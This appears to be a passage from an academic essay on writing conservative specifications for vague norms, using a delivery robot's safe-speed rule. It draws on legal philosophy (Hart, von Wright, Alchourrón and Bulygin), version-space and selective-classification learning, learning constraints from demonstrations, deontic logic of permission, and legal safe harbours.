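The delivery robot's rule, v ≤ min(d, 1.0), can go wrong in this way. With a metre of clearance it permits 1.0 m/s, as does every sharpening in both of the original families. Suppose that on dry pavement the brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s every second. If we ignore the time it takes to react, the distance it needs to stop is

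v²/(2a),

where a is the braking rate. At 1.0 m/s this comes to 0.25 metres, so if the robot veers towards the pedestrian it can stop with plenty of room. Now suppose that the pavement slopes and is covered in wet ice, so that the brakes manage only 0.2 m/s every second. The robot needs 2.5 metres to stop. If it slides towards the pedestrian, it crosses the metre between them and hits them at

√(v² − 2ad) = √(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.77 m/s.

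It has kept to its specification throughout, and a proof would confirm this.

Hart could fairly say that the problem isn't the word "safe". Unlike "vehicle", it names the purpose of the norm, and anyone who understands it knows that ice matters. Schauer suggests that a rule requiring drivers to be "reasonable and prudent" may have no clear cases on its language alone. That seems too strong, since nobody needs further guidance to condemn driving at full speed through a crowd. But the robot applies a formula, not the word "safe", and the formula's author had ordinary pavements in mind. The sharpening v ≤ d is admissible on those pavements but not on ice, where it permits a plainly unsafe speed. The unchanged specification doesn't reflect this change in which sharpenings are admissible.

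### Writing the purpose into the rule

The author can reply that if the purpose matters, it belongs in the rule. Since the robot should be able to stop before it reaches anyone, the rule becomes:

v ≤ min(d, 1.0, √(2ad)).

On dry pavement, the extra condition has no effect. On ice, it lowers the limit from 1.0 to 0.63 m/s at one metre of clearance and to 0.89 m/s at two metres. The condition is better than an "unless there is ice" clause because it also covers wet leaves, worn brakes and heavy loads, if the robot can estimate its braking rate.

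A specification of the clear cases covers only the purpose its author thought of. Suppose people are hurrying out of a burning building along a narrow pavement, and a robot creeps past them at 0.3 m/s. It can stop in time for each of them, but it is blocking their way out. The author could add a condition about emergencies, but then "emergency" would need a definition. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, warns that definitions and exceptions tend to need further definitions and exceptions.

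Real rules have developed this way. The park rules of Cabarrus County define a vehicle as a means of conveyance of any kind, except baby carriages and bicycles or tricycles without motors. Read literally, the definition still covers a wheelchair. The American Uniform Vehicle Code used to class motorized wheelchairs as motor vehicles, which kept them off pavements. According to ADA Chronicles, the Code's drafters eventually changed this, reasoning that such a wheelchair is "nothing more than a substitute for legs". By then, cities had spent money on kerb ramps for people the old classification barred from using them.

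Formal languages can represent exceptions neatly once somebody has written them. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) builds on Catala, a programming language for statutes in which a general rule applies unless one of its listed exceptions does. If two exceptions apply at once, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing between them. But if the relevant exception is missing, the general rule applies without any warning, as it did on the ice.

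The same paper discusses the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent, which deals with this better. Horty drops the idea of a core of meaning and looks at how past decisions ranked the reasons on each side. Suppose a court banned mopeds from the park because they are fast enough to endanger walkers, and gave this more weight than people's enjoyment of riding them. A motor scooter raises the same two reasons, so the court must ban it too. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has weighed, so the precedents leave the court free to decide either way. Similarly, an unweighed reason could mean that a speed the robot's formula allows is no longer clearly permitted. The robot would first have to recognize that ice or a fire is a reason, and a formula that mentions only speed, clearance and braking can't help it do that.

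A language model might be able to judge whether an act serves a norm's purpose, and its judgment would be less risky if it could only withdraw permission. An act would then have to satisfy the formula and also serve the norm's purpose under every plausible account of that purpose. This would combine Hart's condition with Fuller's, so the author wouldn't have to choose between them. It would also rule out the memorial truck and some other harmless things, and if the model failed to detect the fire, the robot would carry on as before.

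A purpose check would be harder to accept if it applied to people, because it could punish someone who had read the rule and obeyed its wording. When a robot's purpose check overrides its formula, the usual result is a late delivery. In Fuller's station example, a judge who goes by purpose fines a man for lying down with a blanket, although the statute mentions only sleep and he was awake.

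## Learning the clearly permitted region from labelled cases

Every version of the robot's rule so far has required someone to write a formula for "safe speed". People often find it easier to judge particular cases, and a program can learn from those judgments. People label some passes as safe or unsafe, and the author chooses a class of candidate rules, or hypotheses. The program discards every hypothesis that gets a labelled case wrong. The robot then does only what all the remaining hypotheses permit, so nobody has to write down a boundary.

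### Keeping every rule that fits

Computer scientists call the remaining hypotheses the version space, a term from Tom Mitchell's work in the 1970s. Suppose the robot passes people at a clearance of half a metre, each hypothesis is a speed limit of the form v ≤ c, and people have labelled 0.3 and 0.4 m/s safe and 0.9 m/s unsafe. Every limit from 0.4 up to (but not including) 0.9 m/s fits these labels. These limits all permit speeds up to 0.4 m/s and forbid speeds of 0.9 m/s and above, but they differ in between, so the robot may travel at up to 0.4 m/s. The remaining hypotheses correspond to admissible sharpenings, and the labelled cases correspond to settled cases.

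The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* gives an example with more features. A program has to learn on which days a man enjoys his water sport, from six features such as sky, temperature and wind. Only six of the 973 possible hypotheses fit all four labelled days. All six classify any sunny, warm day with a strong wind as enjoyable, even if no labelled day matches it exactly. Only three of them classify a sunny, warm day with a light wind as enjoyable. As with the robot's nested limits, the program only has to check the strictest hypothesis to confirm that all six classify a day as enjoyable.

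Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, formally defined this kind of caution. A learner is reliable if its program answers "yes" only to cases that fall under the concept and "no" only to cases that don't. The program may also answer "I don't know", so one that always gives this answer is reliable but useless. They therefore also required that, with high probability, the program gives this answer to only a small fraction of cases.

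Their example is a simplified definition of a "dependent" in American tax law, which combines financial support, income, family relationship, age and college attendance. A teacher gives examples of one part of the definition at a time, and the learner keeps a list of every formula for that part that fits the examples. If asked about a taxpayer's orphaned great-great-great-granddaughter, the program can answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. It can also identify which part of the definition caused the doubt and request more examples of that part. This would help the robot, which might have plenty of evidence about speeds but none about whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian.

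El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that a learner that must never err does best by answering exactly when all the hypotheses in the version space agree. This policy gives it the greatest possible coverage, which is the probability that it answers a random case. If two hypotheses in the version space disagree on a case, the labelled cases don't rule out either one, so any answer might be wrong. A learner that is certain never to err must therefore stay silent on every such case.

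### How quickly the doubt shrinks

If there are only N hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that after n random labelled cases the coverage is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

With 20 hypotheses and 1,000 labelled cases, the learner has a 95% chance of covering at least 98.3% of future cases, assuming they resemble the labelled ones. If they don't, the learner may refuse more often, but it will still make no mistakes as long as the true rule is among the hypotheses.

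A speed limit can take infinitely many values, so it needs a different argument. Suppose n random passes are labelled and a new one arrives. The new pass is undecided only if it is closer to the true limit than every labelled pass on its side. At most two of the n + 1 passes are the closest on their side, and each pass is equally likely to be the new one. The chance that the new pass is undecided is therefore about 2/(n + 1), or 2% after 99 labelled cases. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) add up these chances in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* and find at most 2 log T undecided cases in a sequence of T, which is about 14 in the first 1,000.

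Suppose the norm also forbids dawdling, because a slow robot blocks the pavement. The acceptable speeds then form an interval from a to b, both unknown. If every labelled case so far is unacceptable, every untested speed stays undecided, even after a million labels, because it could lie inside or outside a tiny acceptable interval that the labelled cases missed.

Hanneke and Yang introduced the star number to separate these two kinds of class. It is the largest number of cases for which some hypothesis has, for each case, a rival that disagrees with it on that case alone. For a single limit the star number is 2, because moving the limit in either direction affects the nearest case on that side before any case further away. For intervals it is infinite, because any number of cases can each have a tiny interval that contains none of the others. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) shows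 that it is also infinite for straight-line boundaries in two or more dimensions. According to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015), the undecided share after n cases is at most roughly the star number divided by n, however the cases are distributed.

An infinite star number sounds fatal for a conservative specification, but the robot refuses undecided acts anyway, so it loses nothing by confusing them with forbidden ones. What matters is how many acceptable acts it refuses:

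| Hypotheses | Star number | Undecided cases, at worst | Acceptable cases refused, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One upper limit | 2 | about 2/(n + 1) | about 1/(n + 1) |
| Acceptable speeds form one interval | infinite | all unseen cases | about 2/(n + 1) |
| All speeds acceptable outside one interval | infinite | all unseen cases | all unseen cases |
| Straight-line boundary in two dimensions | infinite | all unseen cases | all unseen cases |

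In the second row, the robot refuses an acceptable speed only if that speed is lower or higher than every speed already labelled acceptable. More generally, Hanneke shows that if the overlap of any two hypotheses is itself a hypothesis, the error rate of the strictest rule that fits the data falls in proportion to 1/n, even where the star number is infinite.

The third row is the dangerous one, where every speed is fine except perhaps for a narrow band in which the motor's whine upsets guide dogs. However many speeds people have approved, the band could lie between any two of them, so the robot may use only the exact speeds they approved. The fourth row comes from an example by El-Yaniv and Wiener in which the safe cases lie on one arc, the unsafe cases lie on another, and the arcs bulge towards each other. A straight line can always separate a new point on either arc from its labelled neighbours.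 This is a worst case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that coverage is good when the cases come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

Goel and colleagues argue that a learner that abstains whenever it isn't certain can be too conservative. For intervals, they suggest treating a new case like its labelled neighbours if those on both sides have the same label. For the whine, this strategy errs at most once, because the mistake reveals where the band is. Startling one dog might be acceptable if the result is a working robot, but the same strategy would be indefensible if the hidden band were a range of lethal drug doses.

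### Assuming that similar cases get similar verdicts

With images or text, there is no obvious list of simple rules to serve as hypotheses. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) instead limits how sharply a classifier's output may change between similar cases. A neural network first turns each image into a point, and the distance between two points measures how different the images are. For each class, a classifier has a margin, which is its score for that class minus its best score for any other. The method assumes that this margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, a condition called Lipschitz continuity. If a labelled picture of a cat has a "cat" margin of at least m, then an image at distance r from it has a "cat" margin of at least m − L·r and a "dog" margin of at most −m + L·r. The method labels an image only when such bounds guarantee that every classifier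 in the version space agrees on the label.

Khosravani tested the method on 10,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 26,032 pictures of house-number digits (SVHN), labelling between 0.5% and 5% of them. These are the largest shares of each collection on which the method could certify agreement:

| Collection | How the program chose images to label | 0.5% labelled | 5% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | To cover as many neighbours as possible | 80% | 85% |
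| Photographs | At random | 51% | 85% |
| Photographs | Farthest from those already chosen | 14% | 42% |
| Digits | To cover as many neighbours as possible | 78% | 61% |
| Digits | At random | 68% | 84% |
| Digits | Farthest from those already chosen | 34% | 58% |

Coverage of 80% from 50 labelled photographs is impressive, although the network had already trained on a separate set of images. In one row, coverage fell as labels were added. That can't happen with a fixed class of hypotheses, because a new label only removes members. Here, adding labels also means retraining the classifier, which changes L and the margins. Khosravani calls the method conservative by design and reports that in several settings it covers fewer images than methods that answer whenever the classifier is confident enough. The certificate shows only that the classifiers agree with one another, so they could all be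 wrong.

The Lipschitz assumption is riskier for norms than for recognising cats in pictures. A single word can make a message to a job applicant discriminatory. A network that places the versions with and without that word close together could give both the same verdict.

### Safe sets from demonstrations

Robots often learn from demonstrations, which show only acceptable conduct. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer what is unacceptable by assuming that they know what the demonstrator was trying to minimize, such as path length. On that assumption, any shorter path that the demonstrator could have taken but didn't must have broken some constraint. Their method generates such paths and uses them to work out which states are certainly forbidden. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) relies on the same inference for robots that follow instructions in ordinary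 language. The inference is weak where people have other reasons for a detour, such as habit or courtesy. A list of certainly forbidden states also isn't enough for a conservative specification, which must state what is certainly permitted.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, find the permitted region directly, without knowing the demonstrators' goals. They describe each way of behaving by its average features, such as speed and closeness to pedestrians, and assume that every safety constraint sets a maximum for some weighted sum of these features. Suppose one safe courier averages 1.0 for speed and 0.2 for closeness, and another averages 0.4 and 0.6. Any constraint that both satisfy also holds at the midpoint, 0.7 and 0.4. The same is true of every weighted average of safe demonstrations, so the set of all these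 averages, called the convex hull of the demonstrations, is safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed safe, because for any behaviour outside the hull there are constraints that fit all the demonstrations and forbid that behaviour.

In a simulation of a car at a four-way junction, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. Every solution it found within the safe set was in fact safe, and when it found none, the car stood still before the junction. After learning from left and right turns, it also drove straight ahead safely. Methods that instead inferred the demonstrators' goals mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

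The choice of features is crucial. Suppose one courier passes a pedestrian a metre to the left and another a metre to the right. If the only feature is sideways position, the average of the two passes also counts as safe, even though it goes through the pedestrian. Distance from the pedestrian is a better feature, because a collision then falls outside the safe set. Lindner and colleagues name the need for suitable features as a main limitation, along with the assumption that every demonstration is safe. Their constraints also apply to expected totals, so a policy can satisfy them and still make one pass that is much too close.

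Researchers have since looked for ways to enlarge the safe set. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) generates new robot positions by varying the demonstrated ones, and keeps those that pass checks such as whether the target is still in the camera's view. The guarantee then depends on the checks as well as the demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) requests new demonstrations close to the suspected boundary, where they are most informative. The start and end points of each demonstration must be safe by a fixed margin under the current estimate and have a minimum probability of being safe. For a vague norm, the equivalent would be to ask people about the passes that the surviving hypotheses classify differently.

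### When a borderline case gets a label

A unanimous version space is guaranteed to be right only if the labels are correct and the true rule is among the hypotheses, as the textbook chapter states. A single wrong label permanently removes the true rule. If the rule is one upper speed limit, the clearly permitted region extends to the fastest speed that anyone has labelled safe, so a careless "safe" label, unlike a careless "unsafe" one, can raise the robot's speed everywhere.

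Even careful labellers have a problem with vague norms, because a borderline case has no correct label. Suppose the hypotheses are v ≤ k·d, with k from 1 to 2, and a labeller who must answer yes or no calls a speed of 0.8 m/s at a clearance of half a metre safe. This label removes every k below 1.6, so the robot may now move at 1.6 m/s at a clearance of one metre, although the stricter sharpenings are as reasonable as before. The theory assumes, much as epistemicists do, that labels gradually reveal an exact boundary, so the undecided gap shrinks towards zero as they accumulate. If the norm is vague, that final precision comes from the labelling procedure.

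A simple remedy is to let labellers answer "borderline" and to learn only from the other cases. The gap then shrinks until only the borderline zone is left. If a tenth of passes are borderline, the robot will keep refusing about a tenth of them, no matter how many labels it collects.

Labellers can also disagree about what is clear. If a care-home resident labels 0.4 m/s at two metres unsafe and the operator labels 0.8 m/s at the same clearance safe, no upper limit fits both labels and the version space is empty. The textbook chapter treats this as a sign of wrong labels or an inadequate class of hypotheses, but the resident and the operator may both have used the word "safe" correctly. The program must raise an alarm when the version space is empty, because otherwise every act would pass, as with an empty set of sharpenings. A better design keeps a separate version space for each labeller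 and permits an act only if it passes in all of them. The author must then decide whose labels count, which is the problem of admissibility again.

### When the true norm is missing from the class

If the hypotheses mention only speed and clearance, a unanimous version space can be wrong on ice, just as the written formula was. A similar problem can arise with fairness when people label individual loan decisions as fair or unfair. If each hypothesis uses only one applicant's file, none can represent a pattern of decisions that is unfair to a group, so the program may approve every decision in such a pattern.

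The textbook chapter shows that if every possible rule is allowed, exactly half of the surviving rules permit any given unseen case, because each rule can be paired with another that differs from it only on that case. The robot could then only repeat acts that people had already approved. Somebody therefore has to restrict the class of rules, and this is partly a value judgment, like the choice of sharpenings.

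A weaker guarantee is available when both assumptions are doubtful. The method in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) keeps every hypothesis whose error rate on the labelled cases is close to the lowest, and answers only when all of these agree. A few wrong labels no longer eliminate a good hypothesis. With high probability, each answer matches that of the best hypothesis in the class, so the robot will ignore ice if that hypothesis does.

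## Weak permission, strong permission and rules for unlisted acts

A robot that acts only where all its remaining hypotheses agree treats every undecided speed as forbidden, even though nobody has forbidden them. Another robot could treat them all as allowed. Legal philosophers and logicians have long studied this choice, mostly for acts that a legal code doesn't list.

### Two ways for an act to be permitted

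An obligation requires someone to do something, and a prohibition requires them not to do it. Each can be defined in terms of the other, since an obligation to stop at a kerb is a prohibition on failing to stop there. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright at first accepted a similar definition of permission, as the absence of a prohibition, but he gave it up in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his St Andrews lectures *Norm and Action*, now in the Gifford Archives.

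Von Wright's reason was that nobody can list every possible act in advance, because new skills and institutions create new ones. His example is drunkenness, which he says was impossible before the discovery of distilling. Beer is older than distilling, but a delivery robot whose next model can climb stairs illustrates the same point. Any authority will therefore have issued norms about some acts and never considered others. Von Wright calls an act weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. It is strongly permitted if the authority's norms also cover it, either because the authority decided to permit it or because the permission follows from its other norms.

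Suppose a city's code for delivery robots permits them to pass people at up to 0.5 m/s when the clearance is half a metre, forbids anything above 1.5 m/s, and is silent about the speeds in between:

| Speed at half a metre | Does a norm forbid it? | Does a norm permit it? | Weakly permitted | Strongly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.8 m/s | no | no | yes | no |
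| 1.6 m/s | yes | no | no | no |

The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin also distinguished norms from norm-propositions, as Åqvist (2008) explains. A norm commands, permits or prohibits something, whereas a norm-proposition reports what some authority's norms command, permit or prohibit. "Robots may pass at 0.4 m/s" can be either the city's permission or a lawyer's report of it. The city has neither permitted nor prohibited 0.8 m/s, so "Robots may pass at 0.8 m/s" can only be a report that there is no prohibition.

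Some philosophers doubt that permissive norms are a separate kind of norm. Monti (2013), in *Sin permiso*, reconstructs the Danish jurist Alf Ross's arguments against them and finds Alchourrón and Bulygin's replies unsatisfactory. One sceptical thesis is that an authority could always repeal a prohibition instead of issuing a permission. *Normas permisivas y clausura de los sistemas normativos* answers that permissive norms are still useful, especially for settling the status of everything the other norms don't cover. The dispute hardly affects a conservative specification. If the robot starts from the rule that everything unlisted is forbidden, each permission on its list is an exception to that prohibition, which a sceptic can accept.

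### Closure rules

Sucar, in *Regla de clausura y contingencia del derecho*, explains Alchourrón and Bulygin's names for the different ways norms can leave a case open. If an operator's rules cover dry days, dry nights and wet days but assign no status to driving on wet nights, there is a normative gap. If the robot's clearance sensor fails, there is a knowledge gap, because a fact about the case is missing. If all the facts are known but it is unclear whether 0.8 m/s counts as "safe", there is a recognition gap, which is the kind that vagueness produces. There is also an axiological gap when the norms settle a case without taking into account a feature that ought to matter, as happened with the robot's formula on ice.

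A closure rule assigns a status to whatever the other norms leave open. The familiar one is "what is not forbidden is permitted", which can be called default-permit. Some legal theorists, including Hans Kelsen, used it to argue that the law has no gaps. Alchourrón and Bulygin replied with a dilemma about the word "permitted":

1. If it means weakly permitted, the rule amounts to "what is not forbidden is not forbidden". This is true of every code, however many gaps it has, so it closes none of them.
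2. If it means strongly permitted, the rule amounts to "whenever no norm forbids an act, some norm permits it". This is true of some codes and false of others, depending on what their authorities have enacted.

Von Wright similarly thought that the principle could be a norm permitting everything not already forbidden, and that a legal order may or may not contain such a norm. In *La clausura interna de los sistemas normativos*, Spector (2013) reports Bulygin's conclusion that only strong permissions can close a system, and defends the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's closure rule against it. Spector reads legal statements as practical claims about what to do, not reports about norms, and holds that the rule follows from the logic of such claims. Alchourrón and Bulygin have the stronger argument if the question is what a given authority has enacted. Whoever writes a specification can avoid the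 question by enacting a closure rule.

The wording of that rule needs care, because a similar emptiness threatens it when the norm is vague. Under each sharpening, every speed is either permitted or forbidden. "What is not forbidden is permitted" is therefore true under all of them, and so is "what is not permitted is forbidden", but neither helps the robot decide about 0.8 m/s at half a metre. To decide borderline speeds, the rule has to refer to the clear cases. Default-permit becomes "whatever is not clearly forbidden is permitted", which gives

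v ≤ max(2d, 1.5).

Default-deny becomes "whatever is not clearly permitted is forbidden", which is the robot's existing rule, v ≤ min(d, 1.0).

Default-permit allows all the borderline speeds, and default-deny forbids them all. At two metres, default-deny limits the robot to 1 m/s, while default-permit lets it pass at 4 m/s, a runner's pace, because one family of sharpenings allows that speed and default-permit requires only one.

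Default-deny has a logical problem that default-permit doesn't. Suppose no norm permits the robot to pass at 0.8 m/s, and none permits it to refrain. Default-deny then forbids both, but the robot must do one or the other. Von Wright concluded that the unrestricted rule is absurd unless, for every possible result, the code permits either bringing it about or not bringing it about. He suggested restricting the rule to acts, so that doing anything unlisted is forbidden and leaving it undone is permitted.

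This repair is harder to apply to a machine that is already moving. Von Wright points out that "smoking prohibited" orders a person who is smoking to perform an act, such as throwing the cigarette away. Similarly, a robot rolling at 0.8 m/s has to brake when its clearance shrinks to half a metre. Braking is an act, so default-deny forbids it if the list contains only passing speeds. The author therefore has to list the robot's way of stopping along with its ways of proceeding.

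### Permission in input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre gave weak and strong permission exact definitions in 2003, using what they called input/output logic. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that if a is the case, then x ought to be the case. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, extend the definitions to sixteen logics of this kind. In one of the simplest, facts go in and obligations come out in three steps:

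1. Work out everything that follows logically from the facts A.
2. Find every norm whose condition a is among the results, and collect its requirement x.
3. Add everything that follows logically from those requirements.

In symbols, where G is the set of norms and Cn stands for logical consequences, the obligations are

O(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

An act x is weakly permitted if "not x" isn't among these obligations. To test whether x is strongly permitted, we can add one of the code's permissive norms to G as if it were an obligation and check whether x is among the resulting obligations. We add only one because acts that are permitted separately may not be permitted together. Alice may be allowed to drink and allowed to drive, but not to drink and drive. Similarly, a robot might be permitted to travel at 1.0 m/s and to pass within half a metre of someone, but not to do both at once.

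Makinson and van der Torre also require permissions and prohibitions to be coherent with each other. There must be no possible situation in which the norms make one thing obligatory and strongly permit something incompatible with it. If a code meets this condition, everything obligatory is strongly permitted and everything strongly permitted is weakly permitted.

A code can fail the test even though each norm looks sensible. Suppose the city permits 0.5 m/s at half a metre and also forbids robots to exceed 0.3 m/s outside care homes. Outside a care home, at half a metre, 0.5 m/s is strongly permitted and also forbidden, so it isn't even weakly permitted. Such conflicts come from norms that other people add later. Norms taken directly from the admissible sharpenings can't conflict this way as long as there is at least one sharpening, because no speed can be permitted under all of them and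 also forbidden under all of them.

Olszewski and colleagues suggest treating an express permission as an exception. If parking is forbidden but a norm permits it at weekends, the ban doesn't apply then. They prove that on this reading, adding permissions can never make a coherent code incoherent. Treating the permission as an exception is right for parking, but outside the care home it would let the robot pass at 0.5 m/s. A conservative specification needs the prohibition to override the permission.

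### Permission to do one thing or another

"You may pass at 0.2 or 0.4 m/s" sounds like permission for each speed. Logicians call the inference from "A or B is permitted" to "A is permitted and B is permitted" free-choice permission. Von Wright's example was "you may work or relax", which normally leaves the choice to the listener.

Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, show that a logic can't simply add this inference. Many logics of permission already assume that if doing one thing entails doing another, permission for the one entails permission for the other. The two principles together have a disastrous result:

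1. If the robot travels at 0.4 m/s, it travels at 0.4 or 3 m/s.
2. So if it may travel at 0.4 m/s, it may travel at 0.4 or 3 m/s.
3. By free choice, it may then travel at 0.4 m/s and it may travel at 3 m/s.

Since any act could replace 3 m/s, a single permission makes everything permissible. Governatori and Rotolo keep a version of free choice and drop the assumption behind step 2. Another reason to drop it is a case Olszewski and colleagues describe, in which a patient may take two medicines together but the first is dangerous without the second. Taking both entails taking the first, but permission to take both shouldn't yield permission to take the first by itself.

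Free choice can also fail without this explosion. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, etiquette allows a dinner guest to eat or to talk, but not to talk while eating. Once the guest starts eating, unrestricted free choice makes talking both permitted and forbidden. They therefore restrict the inference, for strong permissions only. Given a strong permission to do A or B:

- if A is forbidden, B is strongly permitted;
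- if neither is forbidden, each is strongly permitted.

The restricted inference works for the dinner guest but is too generous for a conservative specification. Suppose every sharpening makes it safe to pass a pedestrian on the left or the right, but sharpenings differ on which side is safe. An author might record this as a strong permission to pass on the left or the right. Neither side is clearly forbidden, so the restricted inference would strongly permit both, and the robot could choose a side that some sharpenings forbid. Requiring each side to be clearly permitted first would prevent this, but it would make the either-or permission redundant. It is simpler to write a separate permission for each act and never use "or" within a permission.

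### One movement under several descriptions

Von Wright observes that norms are about types of act, which people carry out through individual acts. A single movement belongs to many types. If the robot rolls through a puddle while passing someone at 0.4 m/s, it passes at a listed speed but also splashes a pedestrian, which is an unlisted type of act.

Default-deny does not settle this case until the author decides whether one or all of an act's descriptions must be on the list. If one is enough, the splash is permitted, but a broad entry such as "deliver parcels" would also permit almost anything the robot did on its way. If all of them must be listed, nothing is permitted, because any movement also has unlisted descriptions such as "passing a man in a green hat".

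Prohibitions extend to unlisted acts more safely than permissions do. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, discuss a law against camping on public streets at any time. The logician Lou Goble had argued that a camper could hardly plead that the law never mentioned Thursday night. The philosopher John Broome replied that the camper breaks the ban on camping at any time, not a further ban on Thursday camping. Governatori and Mullins support Broome, because another norm might permit camping on Tuesdays. They propose that a ban on a broad type of act normally extends to the narrower types it includes, unless a prevailing norm permits them. Permissions can't safely extend this way, because permission to drive would then normally include permission to drive drunk. A list of permitted acts therefore has to describe them more narrowly than a list of forbidden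 acts does.

One remedy is to decide which features count and to describe every act by all of them at once, as Alchourrón and Bulygin do for legal cases. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ elementary cases, and each situation falls under exactly one. If the only features are speed and clearance, every pass has a single description and default-deny gives a single answer. But the robot then can't take the puddle into account. The author can add features, although ten already produce 1,024 cases, and one that matters may still be missing. Such an omission is an axiological gap, which can remain even when every case has an answer and there are no normative gaps.

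### Weak permission when obligations conflict

Maritime law obliges ships to help a vessel in distress nearby. In 2019, however, an Italian decree banned the rescue ship Sea Watch 3 from rescuing migrants in certain parts of the Mediterranean. An Italian tribunal later held that maritime law prevailed, but Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, considers what would follow if neither norm clearly outranked the other. Under maritime law, a ship that is permitted not to help must alert the authorities and keep clear, so whether Sea Watch 3 had to leave the area would depend on whether the conflict left it permitted not to help.

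The definition of weak permission seems to give an easy answer. The conflict prevents us from deriving either obligation, so helping and not helping should both be weakly permitted. Governatori proves that several standard methods don't deliver this result. The methods are non-monotonic, which means that new information can make them withdraw earlier conclusions, as reasoning with exceptions requires. In logic programming, the conflict becomes two rules:

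- helping is obligatory unless it can be shown that not helping is obligatory;
- not helping is obligatory unless it can be shown that helping is obligatory.

Under the well-founded semantics, each obligation depends on the failure of the other, so both remain undefined. Each weak permission depends on the failure of an obligation, so it remains undefined too. The grounded semantics, a method for weighing arguments against each other, also yields neither permission.

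The stable semantics covers each consistent way of resolving the conflict. In one resolution, helping is obligatory and weakly permitted. In the other, not helping is obligatory and weakly permitted. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in both, and so accepts neither permission. This closely resembles supertruth, because "helping is weakly permitted or not helping is weakly permitted" holds in both resolutions, although each half holds in only one.

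Other formal systems do give the expected answer. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) consider a park where one norm keeps vehicles out and another orders them in during an emergency. When both apply and neither is known to be stronger, their logic derives no obligation and counts both entering and staying out as weakly permitted. Governatori and Mullins favour this outcome for law, because a judge who must decide whether some further duty applies can't leave the matter open. In *A Logical Framework for Weak Permissions in Criminal Procedure*, Governatori and Rotolo note that a less demanding, credulous standard of proof, which lets opposing arguments both succeed, can prove that an act and its opposite are both obligatory. Weak permission is then hard to define as the failure to prove an obligation.

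For a robot under default-deny, a missing weak permission usually does no harm, because the robot acts only on strong permissions. It matters when another norm, such as the duty to keep clear, takes effect only if something is permitted. Conflicting obligations can also remove strong permissions. If one by-law requires the robot to leave a fire lane at once and another requires it to stand still while anyone is within half a metre, sceptical reasoning derives neither obligation when they conflict, so it derives neither of the permissions that would follow from them. Unless the list separately permits moving or standing still, the robot needs a fallback action.

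## Lists of permitted conduct in law, software and AI agents

Lawyers and programmers have written lists of permitted conduct for decades, and companies now write them for AI agents, which are language-model programs that run commands, edit files and use websites on someone's behalf. These lists differ most in how they treat an act that isn't on them. Under default-deny, for example, a robot can do only what its list permits.

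### Safe harbours and sure shipwrecks

A safe harbour is a legal rule that treats people as complying with the law if they meet stated conditions. In *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025), the law professor Susan Morse gives the example of E-Verify, a US government service that checks a new employee's details against official records. American law forbids employers from hiring people they know aren't allowed to work, and an employer can be treated as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed. "Reasonable care" is vague. For example, it doesn't settle how closely a manager must examine a document with a smudged date. An employer whose new hire passes the E-Verify check can normally avoid that question.

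Morse points out that a safe harbour doesn't make other conduct illegal. A new employee might instead prove their right to work with a green card. Where E-Verify is voluntary, an employer doesn't break the law by declining to use it, and the standard of reasonable care still applies.

The opposite device, which Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, calls a sure shipwreck, describes conduct that certainly violates the standard. Suppose a city requires delivery robots to pass people at a safe speed and adds one of these devices for passes at half a metre:

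| Rule added by the city | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour up to 0.5 m/s | complies | the word "safe" decides | the word "safe" decides |
| Sure shipwreck above 1.5 m/s | the word "safe" decides | the word "safe" decides | violates |
| Permission up to 0.5 m/s, with default-deny | complies | violates | violates |

A safe harbour doesn't need default-deny, because someone can later apply the standard to conduct outside the list. An operator who runs robots at 0.8 m/s takes a legal risk, but a court may later find that the speed was safe. A robot that has only a list can't apply the standard.

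The blog post *convergence versus bunching* (2015) highlights Morse's claim that safe harbours and sure shipwrecks give people different incentives. With a safe harbour at 0.5 m/s, an operator who would have chosen 0.7 may slow down to gain certainty, but one who would have chosen 0.3 may speed up, because going slower brings no further legal protection. With a sure shipwreck at 1.5 m/s, an operator who would have chosen 1.8 slows to just under the limit, while the other two have no reason to change. A city that sets its safe harbour too high could therefore make its most careful operators less careful.

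Safe harbours can also have vague conditions. The Online Copyright Infringement Liability Limitation Act of 1998 protects websites from liability for material their users post if, among other things, they remove infringing material "expeditiously" after a complaint. An hour is surely quick enough and a year surely isn't, but the Act sets no exact limit. A website that wants certainty has to remove the material well before its speed could be disputed, just as the robot's author chose a speed well below the edge of the clear cases.

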